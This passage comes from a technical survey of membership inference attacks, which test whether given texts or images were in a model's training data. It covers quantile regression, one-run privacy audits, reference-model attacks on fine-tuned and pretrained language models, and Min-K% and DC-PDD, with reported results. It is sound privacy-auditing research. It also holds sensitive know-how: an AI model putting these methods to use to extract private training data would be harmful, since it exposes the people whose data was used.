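The best neighbour attack closed 84% of the gap between the uncalibrated loss and LiRA on undefended models, but only 16% on models trained with differential privacy. Results on undefended CINIC-10 models were similar to those on CIFAR-10, at 22.9% for the loss, 79.1% for the best neighbour attack and 91.3% for LiRA. On undefended CIFAR-100 models, the loss alone found 99.3% of members, so calibration could add almost nothing, and using retrieved neighbours reduced that figure to 74.9%.

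The wrong labels make these rates much higher than they would be for ordinary images. The uncalibrated loss found 23.4% of the CIFAR-10 canaries, but 0.0% of members in Carlini and colleagues' test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The non-members in the new test are mislabelled too, so their loss is usually high. Easy non-members, which cause most of the loss attack's false positives on ordinary images, are therefore rare. The 85.0% measures how much the model leaks about very vulnerable examples, which is what Aerni and colleagues want auditors to measure. It doesn't show that the attack would find 85% of an ordinary training set.

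Rita and colleagues also chose some settings based on the results. They report the best of 36 combinations of generator settings and use the checkpoint that reveals the most about membership. Choosing this way requires already knowing which canaries are members. An auditor knows this, but would need a second set of canaries to measure the chosen settings fairly.

This selection cannot explain most of the improvement on undefended CIFAR-10 models, because retrieved neighbours reached 78.9% without a generator or a checkpoint. The improvement under differentially private training is less certain. Retrieved neighbours scored on the final model did worse there than the uncalibrated loss on all three data sets, so the gain comes from the generated neighbours, whose settings were the best of many.

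Outside attackers rarely have early checkpoints, so the relevant figures for them are 82.6% and 1.97%. They also need a generator that works for their kind of data, which may not exist for data such as medical records. An auditor who trains the target can easily save checkpoints.

### Predicting a threshold with quantile regression

An attacker can also use many non-members at once to learn how difficulty varies between examples. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) collect examples that the target did not train on and record the target's score for each. They train a second model to predict a high quantile of the score from the example. For an FPR of 1%, it predicts the 99th percentile, which only 1% of comparable non-members should exceed. The attack flags a candidate as a member if its score is above the prediction.

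The second model doesn't need the target's architecture. It learns by minimising the pinball loss, which penalises errors in the two directions differently. For an FPR of α,

pinball loss = α × (threshold − score) if the score is below the threshold

pinball loss = (1 − α) × (score − threshold) if the score is above it

At α = 1%, a threshold 1 point above the score gives a loss of 0.01, and one 1 point below it gives a loss of 0.99. A small increase in the threshold therefore adds α per point to the loss for each non-member below it and subtracts 1 − α per point for each non-member above it. These changes cancel out when a share α of the non-members is above the threshold.

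Bertran and colleagues prove that a model that minimises the expected pinball loss has an FPR of exactly α if it can add any constant to its predictions. If it can also shift its predictions for particular groups of examples, the FPR is correct within each group, but it can still be wrong for an individual example. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* notes that Ye and colleagues' attack avoids this problem.

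On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Bertran and colleagues had only 25,000 non-members for training, so they predicted the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution and calculated the quantiles from those. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, or 4 hours including the search for good settings. On ImageNet, it took 16 hours, or 128 with the search. The best settings were similar across data sets, so later attackers may be able to skip most of the search.

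The table shows the precision at 0.1% FPR against ResNet-50 classifiers, where half of the candidates are members.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all examples | 60.9% | 65.8% | 46.8% |
| LiRA, 2 reference models | 83.2% | 98.7% | 56.0% |
| LiRA, 8 reference models | 93.7% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Quantile regression | 64.5% | 85.4% | 99.6% |

On ImageNet, quantile regression did better than LiRA with eight reference models. The seemingly small difference in precision implies a TPR of about 28% for quantile regression and 8% for LiRA. On the CIFAR data sets, LiRA was much better even with two reference models. Quantile regression may not have helped at all on CIFAR-10 at this FPR, because the paper's appendix gives its precision as 59.7%, slightly below the single threshold's. On census and other tabular data, one regression model performed about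 as well as LiRA with 16 to 64 reference models.

Bertran and colleagues also report that the attack with the lowest pinball loss on non-members was always the best, but their detailed results include an exception. Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, quantile regression had a slightly lower pinball loss than LiRA at 0.1% FPR, but its precision was 66%, compared with 95% for LiRA. A reliable link would be useful because an attacker can measure pinball loss without knowing any members.

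### A later test of quantile regression

Zarifzadeh and colleagues re-tested quantile regression using its designers' code. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and ImageNet, it had a higher AUC than the raw loss but a lower AUC than RMIA with one reference model. At 0.01% FPR, quantile regression found 0.08% of members on CIFAR-10, while RMIA found 1.19%. On ImageNet, both found 0.06%.

On ImageNet, the TPR in the re-test was only 6 times the FPR, far below the ratio of about 280 that Bertran and colleagues reported. The stricter FPR probably doesn't explain the gap, because the ratio normally rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The two papers used different target models, so the strong result may depend on the target.

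Zarifzadeh and colleagues also argue that the attack requires a lot of computation, because it needs several training runs to find good settings and a separate model for each FPR. But the version that predicts a normal distribution provides a threshold for any FPR without separate models. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that quantile regression performed consistently across training settings and algorithms, including differentially private training.

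### Audits of a single training run

These methods are especially useful for auditing differentially private training. A proof gives an upper limit on the privacy parameter ε, and an audit estimates a lower limit from an attack. If the lower limit is above the claimed upper limit, the proof or the software contains an error. Audits traditionally required hundreds of training runs.

Steinke and colleagues need only one. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and scores all the canaries. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries are members and the lowest-scoring ones are non-members, and makes no guess about the rest. Ignoring a small correction, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to

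exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + 1)

At ε = 1.1, this is 75%. Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right. If ε were below about 1.6, the auditor would get at least 90 right less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can report a lower limit of 1.6 on ε with 95% confidence.

A better membership score produces more correct guesses, which raises the lower limit on ε. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) replaced the uncalibrated score with a quantile regression score. They audited CIFAR-10 classifiers in seven settings, using Steinke and colleagues' procedure and a newer one in which the auditor guesses which canary in a small group was a member. The new score raised the average lower limit in 11 of the 14 comparisons. With 47,500 training images and Steinke and colleagues' procedure, the average limit rose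 from 0.16 to 0.21. All these limits were below 0.5, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they remain far from the theoretical ε. They left the canaries' labels unchanged because early tests showed no benefit from flipping them.

Rita and colleagues' best neighbour attack raised the lower limit on CIFAR-10 from 1.29 to 1.78, compared with 2.99 for LiRA. Retrieved neighbours alone raised it to 1.49 but lowered the TPR at 0.1% FPR. The limit can rise while the TPR falls because an audit also counts correct guesses about non-members, while the TPR depends only on the top of the ranking.

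In all three papers, the researchers tried many numbers of guesses and reported the highest lower limit. This makes the stated 95% confidence too high, as Steinke and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest choosing the number of guesses on one set of observations and running the audit on another.

A low limit can also come from the statistics rather than the score. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit one normal distribution to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded canaries, then calculate ε from the two distributions instead of reducing each score to a guess. For a CIFAR-10 model with a theoretical ε of 8, they obtained a lower limit of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues' procedure and 4.7 for the newer one. Their method requires access to every training step, so an auditor who has only the finished model cannot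 use it.

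## Reference models for language models

An attacker may not have to train a reference model for a language model, because developers often publish several sizes of the same model, as well as the base models that other people fine-tune. How well these models work as references depends mostly on whether the disputed text was in the fine-tuning data or in the much larger pretraining data.

### Text that any language model predicts well

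Some kinds of text have a low average loss under any competent language model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they tried to recover training data from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters). They generated 200,000 passages with the model and inspected those with the lowest loss. Most of the false positives repeated a phrase such as "I love you" over and over. The model also had a low loss on very common text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100.

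Repetitive text has a low loss because the model can copy from earlier in the same passage. Suppose a 256-token passage repeats a 10-token phrase. If the first 10 tokens have a loss of 3 each and the remaining 246 have a loss of 0.05 each, the average loss is 0.17, even if the model never trained on the phrase.

The average token loss is noisier for short texts. If token losses were independent with a standard deviation of 2, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 400 tokens and 0.5 over 16 tokens. Short texts are therefore overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, including the end where an attacker looks for members.

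### Smaller models, compression and lowercase text

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried three corrections. One divides the model's loss by that of a smaller model:

loss ratio = average loss under GPT-2 XL / average loss under a smaller GPT-2

The average loss is also called the log-perplexity, because perplexity is exp(average loss). A low ratio of GPT-2 XL's loss to the smaller model's loss suggests membership. Suppose GPT-2 XL has a loss of 0.17 on the repeated phrase and the smaller model has a loss of 0.20, which gives a ratio of 0.85. On a page of contact details, the losses are 1.2 and 4.0, so the ratio is 0.30. The repeated phrase is the likelier member according to the raw loss, but the page of contact details is likelier according to the ratio.

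Dividing one loss by the other can also reveal easy members, whose losses fall too little for subtraction to detect them. But division exaggerates tiny differences, so losses of 0.02 and 0.06 give a ratio of 0.33 even though they differ by only 0.04.

The smaller GPT-2 models were trained on the same data as GPT-2 XL, so they are IN models, which normally make poor references. They still help because they memorise less. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested this with web addresses that appeared repeatedly in a single training document. When given the start of an address, GPT-2 XL could complete every address that occurred at least 33 times. The medium model, with 345 million parameters, completed half of the addresses, and the smallest, with 117 million, completed none. The effect of memorisation shared by both models cancels out in the ratio, so the ratio favours text that only the larger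 model has memorised.

The compression correction replaces the smaller model with zlib, an ordinary file compressor, and divides the loss by the number of bits in the compressed text. Repetitive text compresses to few bits, so the division raises its score and its low loss no longer makes it look memorized. All the passages in this experiment had 256 tokens. If their lengths had varied, dividing an average loss by a total size would have made longer texts look more memorized.

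The lowercase correction divides a model's perplexity on the original text by the same model's perplexity on the text in lowercase. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two losses, so the correction works like Mattern and colleagues' neighbour attack with one fixed alteration. It suits text with unusual capitalisation, such as headlines and error logs.

For each ranking, the researchers inspected 100 of the top 1,000 passages. They searched for these passages online and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. The table shows how many of each 100 were memorised, for each of three generation methods.

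| Ranking | No prompt | No prompt, high temperature at the start | Prompted with web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Ratio to lowercase text | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Every correction found more memorised text than the raw loss. Compression found the most, but mostly widely copied text such as news headlines and software licences, because a compressor shrinks a licence about as much as ordinary prose, however often the licence appears online. The smaller models found rare content more often. The ratio to the smallest GPT-2 found 13 random-looking strings, such as identification codes, while compression found one. The smaller model may therefore be the better reference when the concern is private data, even though it found less memorised text overall.

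These counts measure precision among generated passages, but they don't give a TPR or an FPR because nobody knows how many of the 200,000 were memorised.

### The base model as a reference

If the target was fine-tuned, its base model is a much better reference, as it is for diffusion models. The two models have the same architecture and tokenizer, so comparing them isolates what fine-tuning changed.

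*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 attack by Mireshghallah and colleagues that used a single reference model against small masked language models, which fill in blanked-out words.

A base model is still an imperfect reference, because fine-tuning also improves the target's predictions on other text about the same subject. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy. The loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members. About 84% of the improvement on members was therefore unrelated to membership.

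Texts with many technical terms improve more than others, whether or not they are members, and this can hide the membership effect of 0.062.

### A reference trained on the target's own output

Fu and colleagues (2024) designed SPV-MIA to build a reference model that has learned the subject but not the members. The attacker prompts the target to generate text, then fine-tunes a copy of the base model on that text. The attacker also compares each candidate's probability with those of paraphrased versions. This takes about 42 runs through a model for each candidate, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026).

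The target may reproduce some members word for word, and the reference would then train on them too. The extra training may also fail to improve the attack. In their own attack, Ilić and colleagues got an AUC of 0.891 with such a reference, built from up to 10,000 generated texts, and 0.895 with the unmodified base model.

Tests of the complete SPV-MIA attack have produced mixed results. Across nine combinations of model and data set, Ilić and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.84 for SPV-MIA and 0.78 for subtracting the base model's loss. On three of Chen and colleagues' data sets, SPV-MIA had a slightly lower AUC than the plain ratio of the target model's loss to the base model's.

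### Comparing losses in short windows

To find a better way to use the base model, Chen and colleagues examined ten million individual tokens. The largest drops in loss after fine-tuning occurred about as often in non-members as in members. They attribute these drops to terms that the model can learn from many documents because they are common throughout the fine-tuning data. Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens whose loss rose after fine-tuning, with a smaller rise in members.

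A few large drops can dominate a document's average loss. Chen and colleagues' attack, WBC (window-based comparison), limits their influence by counting wins instead of measuring their size. It slides a window of a few tokens along the text and records whether the target's total loss in each window is lower than the reference's:

window score = share of windows in which the target has the lower loss

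WBC averages this score over ten window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens.

Consider two made-up texts of six tokens. The numbers are the reference's loss minus the target's, so positive numbers mean that fine-tuning helped.

| | Change at each token | Average | Window sums, length 2 | Window score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 5/5 |
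| Non-member | −0.2, −0.1, 3.0, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.35 | −0.3, 2.9, 2.7, −0.5, −0.3 | 2/5 |

The average ranks the non-member above the member because of one technical term. The window score reverses this order because the member's improvement is spread over the whole text.

Chen and colleagues tested WBC on Pythia-2.8B models, each fine-tuned on one of several data sets, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. On six sets of synthetic text, they report a mean AUC of 0.826 for WBC and 0.754 for the loss ratio, although the paper's introduction gives 0.839 for WBC. The table shows the TPR at 1% and 0.1% FPR for three of these sets.

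| Data set | Raw loss | Loss ratio | SPV-MIA | WBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 1.7% / 0.1% | 3.7% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0.5% | 14.6% / 2.6% |
| Stanford | 2.3% / 0.3% | 8.0% / 1.3% | 7.7% / 1.2% | 19.4% / 3.4% |
| Stories | 2.0% / 0.3% | 9.1% / 2.2% | 7.0% / 1.8% | 16.0% / 3.4% |

At 1% FPR, WBC found roughly two to four times as many members as the loss ratio. At 0.1% FPR, it missed about 97% of members. The estimates at this threshold are uncertain because it allows only 10 false positives among 10,000 non-members. On Khan Academy, for example, WBC found 2.6% of members, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

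Most of WBC's advantage comes from counting wins. When Chen and colleagues used the size of each window's difference instead, the AUC on Khan Academy fell from 0.837 to 0.705. This is almost the same as the loss ratio's 0.703, as expected, since averaging over overlapping windows is nearly the same as averaging over the whole text. Removing the reference model lowered the AUC to 0.569. Using only windows of four tokens lowered the AUC only to 0.834, so the mixture of lengths adds little to the AUC, although it raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 12.6% to 14.6%.

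Chen and colleagues describe the membership signal as local, but they found tokens with extreme changes in loss scattered almost at random through the text, not memorised passages. Short windows seem to help because they average out some noise while confining each large change to a few windows.

WBC's counting needs long texts to work well. Its AUC was 0.606 on texts cut to 64 tokens, compared with 0.833 at 512 tokens. At 64 tokens it still did better than the loss ratio, whose AUC was 0.544.

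### Comparing probabilities where the target is wrong

Ilić and colleagues also look at individual tokens, but use only those that the target gets wrong, meaning that its most probable next token is not the actual one. Their attack, EZ-MIA (for "error zone"), compares the log-probability of the actual token under the target and under the base model:

EZ score = total of the increases / total of the decreases

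Suppose fine-tuning changed the log-probabilities of four wrongly predicted tokens by 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The increases add up to 0.9 and the decreases to 0.3, so the score, which is the ratio of the two, is 3. Doubling every change would leave the score the same. This is useful because rare or unpredictable tokens tend to have large changes whether or not the text is a member.

Looking at errors is useful because training on a text should leave a larger trace at tokens to which the model gave a low probability, even if it still predicts them wrongly afterwards. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, a training step pushes that token's logit upwards in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.95 at p = 0.05.

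Ilić and colleagues checked this on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Among wrongly predicted tokens, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking 69% of the time for members and 52% for non-members. Among correctly predicted tokens, the figures were 32% and 28%. In a smaller test on GPT-2 XL, the EZ score had an AUC of 0.895 when calculated from errors and 0.797 when calculated from correct predictions.

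The same test compared other ways to combine the changes. The share of errors where the probability rose gave an AUC of 0.904, slightly better than the EZ score, while the average change gave 0.877. As in WBC, the direction of the changes was more informative than their average size, though by a much smaller margin.

The main tests used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, each 128 tokens long. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of GPT-2. For Llama-2, which has 7 billion parameters, they used LoRA, which saves memory and computation by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of additional ones. The table compares the TPRs.

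| Model and data | Loss minus base model's loss, at 1% FPR | SPV-MIA, at 1% / 0.1% FPR | EZ-MIA, at 1% / 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 5.2% | 17.5% / 1.8% | 66.3% / 14.0% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 2.0% | 18.1% / 2.3% | 39.4% / 9.8% |
| GPT-2, XSum (news) | 14.7% | 31.4% / 5.4% | 82.6% / 33.1% |
| Llama-2, WikiText | 2.5% | 5.4% / 1.0% | 9.4% / 2.0% |
| Llama-2, AG News | 3.8% | 15.8% / 1.6% | 46.7% / 14.6% |
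| Llama-2, XSum | 5.5% | 5.3% / 0.5% | 17.6% / 4.3% |

EZ-MIA did best in every row, and it needs only one run through each of the two models per candidate. On Enron emails, however, it had an AUC of 0.886 against an 8-billion-parameter model but found only 3.3% of members at 1% FPR, barely more than the 2.9% found using the raw loss.

### How much depends on the fine-tuning

Neither paper tests the other's attack, and their numbers are not comparable. On Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 model, WBC and the loss ratio both had an AUC of 0.505, barely above chance, while Ilić and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99 on theirs. The data and training settings can evidently matter more than the choice of attack. WBC was weak against Pythia-2.8B but did better against GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the Khan Academy texts, where it found 56.6% of members at 1% FPR and 20.9%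 at 0.1% FPR.

The fine-tuning method also makes a large difference to how many members an attack finds. On XSum, Ilić and colleagues found 99.0% of Llama-2's members at 1% FPR after full fine-tuning and 17.6% after LoRA. At 0.1% FPR, they found 98.1% and 4.3%. They used the same learning rate and number of passes for both methods, so the LoRA models may have learned less. As Chen and colleagues reduced the number of parameters that LoRA could train, WBC's AUC also fell, from 0.748 to 0.578, but the model's perplexity got worse.

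Fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 8 roughly halved WBC's TPR on Khan Academy, to 7.8% at 1% FPR and 1.3% at 0.1% FPR. Another defence, paraphrasing the most influential training texts, reduced the attack to random guessing.

More fine-tuning data makes each member harder to detect. When Ilić and colleagues increased the number of members from 10,000 to 250,000, EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724, and the AUC for subtracting the base model's loss fell from 0.684 to 0.595.

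### References of another size or family

An attacker may not know which base model the developer started from. Chen and colleagues attacked the Pythia-2.8B model fine-tuned on Khan Academy texts using several other references:

| Reference model | AUC, loss ratio / WBC | TPR at 1% FPR, loss ratio / WBC | TPR at 0.1% FPR, loss ratio / WBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (the true base model) | 0.703 / 0.837 | 3.7% / 14.6% | 0.3% / 2.6% |
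| Pythia-1.4B | 0.692 / 0.774 | 3.4% / 7.7% | 0.3% / 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.695 / 0.769 | 3.7% / 7.1% | 0.2% / 1.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.656 / 0.692 | 2.9% / 6.2% | 0.1% / 1.1% |
| GPT-J-6B (another family) | 0.685 / 0.673 | 3.8% / 4.4% | 0.2% / 0.3% |

WBC depends much more than the loss ratio on having the true base model as its reference. With GPT-J instead, WBC lost nearly all its advantage. Chen and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and tokenization add noise to each window, and that averaging over the whole document smooths out this noise.

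EZ-MIA's performance also depends on the reference model. Against GPT-2 XL, its AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.789 when DistilGPT-2, a much smaller model from the same family, replaced the original reference. A copy of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text was a better substitute, with an AUC of 0.864.

### Pretraining data and the missing reference

For pretraining data, there is usually no earlier version of the model to compare with. The ideal reference would have the same architecture and nearly the same training data, but without the disputed document. Only the developer could realistically train one for a large commercial model.

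A public model from another developer is a poor substitute, because many developers train on the same web pages. Suppose training on a document lowered the target's loss on it from 2.50 to 2.45. A reference that also trained on the document might have a loss of 2.45, and the difference would be zero. A reference that had not trained on it might have a loss of 2.30 or 2.70 because its training data was a different mixture of text. The error in the difficulty estimate would then be 0.20, four times the membership effect.

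Attacks without reference models have also done poorly on pretraining data. Hayes and colleagues note that these attacks often barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same source, as in the MIMIR benchmark. It was unclear whether better reference models would help or whether pretrained models leak too little for any attack to work.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on C4, a collection of web pages. For each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a pool of documents, then ran online LiRA with 128 reference models. The references shared the target's architecture, training settings and source of data, so the attacker had almost every advantage.

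They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for using computation efficiently, and made one pass through the data, as is usual in pretraining.

| Parameters | Training documents | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
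| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat random guessing every time, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across model sizes and could not fully explain the differences. Training settings may be partly responsible. In another experiment, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass over its training data, and they attribute this low score to a different learning rate.

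More reference models would not have helped much. Doubling their number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model by only 0.2%. RMIA had a higher AUC than LiRA with four reference models (0.643 compared with 0.594), but LiRA did better with 64 (0.678 compared with 0.658). The pattern is similar for image classifiers.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of the 140-million-parameter model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, compared with half of the roughly 14 million documents in the pool. The 713 correct detections are about 0.01% of the members, and the 287 false positives are about 0.004% of the non-members, so the TPR is only about 2.5 times the FPR even at the top of the ranking. If 1% of the candidates were members, only about 2.4% of the documents above this threshold would be members.

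A document could also be detectable without being easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 members and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the most extractable member, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Few passes over a lot of data

In one pass over the data, the model trains on each document once, unless it contains duplicates. Each document influences one update among many thousands, and later updates can weaken its effect. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, documents used near the end of training were easier to detect, which fits this explanation. Longer documents and documents with unusual words were also easier to detect.

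Results for a single document are also unstable. When Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack on 64 target models trained on a given document, the estimated probability of recognising it as a member averaged 0.54, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14. For many documents, the order of the training data and the choice of target model could determine whether the attack was right.

Repeating the data makes the signal much stronger. For a 44-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues compared one pass over a full data set with two passes over half of it, which takes the same amount of training. The AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 documents, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13.

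These gains were mostly in the overall ranking. For the 44-million-parameter model, the second pass did not noticeably improve the TPR at low false positive rates, and it weakened the attack at some of them. The 140-million-parameter model showed a similar reversal over ten passes through 7 million documents, even though its AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

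## Correcting token probabilities by how common the tokens are

An attacker without a good reference model for a pretrained language model can still estimate part of a text's difficulty by counting how often its tokens appear in a public corpus. DC-PDD, the main attack of this kind, was designed to fix a weakness in an earlier attack called Min-K% Prob.

### Min-K% Prob

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the hypothesis that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, while text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their attack ignores the other words:

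Min-K% score = average log-probability of the k% least likely tokens

Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, their log-probabilities are −3.0 and −4.6, and the score is their average, −3.8. A higher score suggests membership. At k = 100, the score is the negative average loss, so Min-K% is a variant of the raw score with no correction for difficulty. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on validation data and chose 20.

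They tested the attack on WikiMIA, which they built from Wikipedia articles about events. The members are 394 articles from before 2017, and the non-members are 394 articles created after the start of 2023. Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 across five models, on both original and paraphrased texts, while the raw loss averaged 0.67.

The improvement was smaller when members and non-members came from the same source. Shi and colleagues mixed 200 examples from each of four question-answering and review data sets into extra training data for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and held out another 200 from each as non-members. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the raw loss.

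### False positives from common words

Language models tend to give common tokens higher probabilities than rare ones. An unseen text made of common words may therefore have no very unlikely tokens, so Min-K% misclassifies it as a member. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) illustrates this with two invented texts. The non-member, which uses words such as "boys" and "great", scores −0.88, while the member, which uses words such as "erudite" and "conundrum", scores −2.94. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.41 and 0.05 for each text's least likely tokens, so Min-K% ranks the non-member as more likely to be a member.

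Zhang and colleagues based their remedy, DC-PDD, on "divergence from randomness", a theory that Amati and van Rijsbergen proposed in 2002 for search engines. In this theory, a word is more informative about a document the further its frequency there departs from its frequency in the whole collection. A word that makes up 1% of one article but a millionth of the collection is a good clue to the article's subject, while "the" is a poor clue because it is about equally common everywhere. DC-PDD replaces the word's frequency in the document with the probability the target model gives it, and its frequency in the collection with its frequency in the model's training data.

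### DC-PDD step by step

The attack has six steps:

1. The attacker runs the text through the target model once and records the probability p of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. The attacker estimates how common each token is. The real training data is usually secret, so Zhang and colleagues count tokens in about 15 gigabytes of public web text. The frequency is q = (count + 1) / (tokens in the corpus + size of the vocabulary).
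3. Each token gets a score of p × −log q.
4. The attacker reduces any score above a cap, a, to a.
5. The attacker averages the scores, counting each distinct token only the first time it appears in the text.
6. If the average reaches a chosen threshold, the attacker calls the text a member.

Adding 1 to each count in step 2 is called Laplace smoothing. Without it, a token missing from the corpus would have a frequency of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. In a corpus of 3 billion tokens, smoothing gives a missing token a frequency of about one in 3 billion, so −log q is about 22.

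Step 5 deals with repetition, which lowers a text's average loss whether or not the model trained on the text. If a passage repeats one ten-token phrase for 256 tokens, DC-PDD uses at most ten scores.

Two tokens that both have a model probability of 0.5 get the same raw score, a log-probability of −0.69. If the first token makes up 5% of the corpus, its DC-PDD score is 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5. If the second makes up one millionth of the corpus, its score is 0.5 × 13.8 = 6.9. Before the cap, a confident prediction therefore counts for much more when the token is rare.

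### What the cap leaves

Zhang and colleagues introduced the cap to stop a few tokens from dominating the average. They set it to 0.01 for WikiMIA and PatentMIA, a benchmark of Chinese patents, and recommend that value in general. But 0.01 is tiny compared with scores of 1.5 and 6.9:

| Token's frequency in the corpus | Score at p = 0.5, before the cap | Score after the cap | Probability at which the token reaches the cap |
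|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.33% |
| 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.11% |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 0.01 | 0.07% |

A token with a frequency of 0.0001 reaches the cap at a probability of about 0.11%, so its score is no higher at 99%. The final score is therefore close to a count of the tokens to which the model gave more than a very low probability. For example, if a text has ten distinct tokens with this frequency, nine with probabilities above 0.11% and one with a probability of 0.02%, it scores 0.0092. If three of the ten have a probability of 0.02%, it scores 0.0076.

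DC-PDD is more like Min-K% than it looks from the formula, because both attacks penalise texts for very unlikely tokens. DC-PDD mostly counts these tokens, while Min-K% also measures how unlikely they are. A token's frequency affects the DC-PDD score mainly by moving the cut-off. In the table, the most common token is 50,000 times as common as the rarest, but its cut-off is less than five times as high.

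For BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts, Zhang and colleagues used a cap of 10. A token with a frequency of 0.0001 can never reach that cap, and a one-in-a-million token reaches it only if the model gives it a probability above 72%. This changes the attack considerably, because the score then depends mostly on tokens the model predicts confidently, with extra weight for rare ones.

### Why the score is not a full divergence

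Zhang and colleagues describe the score as the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities p and the corpus frequencies q. A full cross-entropy would add up p × −log q over every token in the vocabulary at each position. DC-PDD keeps only the term for the token that appears, so the attack can be used when a company reveals the probability of that token but not those of all the alternatives, as with GPT-3.

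The single term doesn't measure how far the model's prediction departs from the token's usual frequency. Suppose a token makes up 5% of the corpus and the model also gives it a probability of 5%. The model has predicted no better than someone who ignores the context, but the token scores 0.15 before the cap and the full 0.01 after it. The log ratio log(p / q) would be zero. Using that ratio would amount to subtracting the score of a reference model that predicts every token from its overall frequency.

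Token frequencies take no account of the surrounding words, so they miss most of what makes text easy to predict. "Angeles" is uncommon on its own but very likely after "Los", so a confident prediction of it there is poor evidence of membership. The same applies to legal formulas and famous quotations, whose individual words may be rare. Topic causes similar errors, because a model trained on thousands of medical papers can predict many rare medical terms in a paper it has never seen. A good reference model would also predict these phrases and terms well, so comparing the target model with it would correct for them.

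### Results on three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested DC-PDD on 250 WikiMIA texts of 128 words each, and on 9,870 BookMIA and 10,000 PatentMIA excerpts of 512 words each. For BookMIA, Shi and colleagues had chosen 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023. All three benchmarks separate members from non-members by date. *Tag&Tab* (2025) notes that critics consider this unsuitable for strict comparisons.

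Each cell below gives the AUC and the TPR at 5% FPR. Min-K%++ is a later version of Min-K% that adjusts each token's log-probability using the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary.

| Benchmark and target | Raw loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | DC-PDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA, GPT-3 | 0.635 / 22.4% | 0.639 / 20.3% | Not possible | 0.725 / 33.6% |
| PatentMIA, Baichuan-13B | 0.608 / 16.6% | 0.643 / 17.0% | 0.625 / 13.0% | 0.699 / 26.4% |
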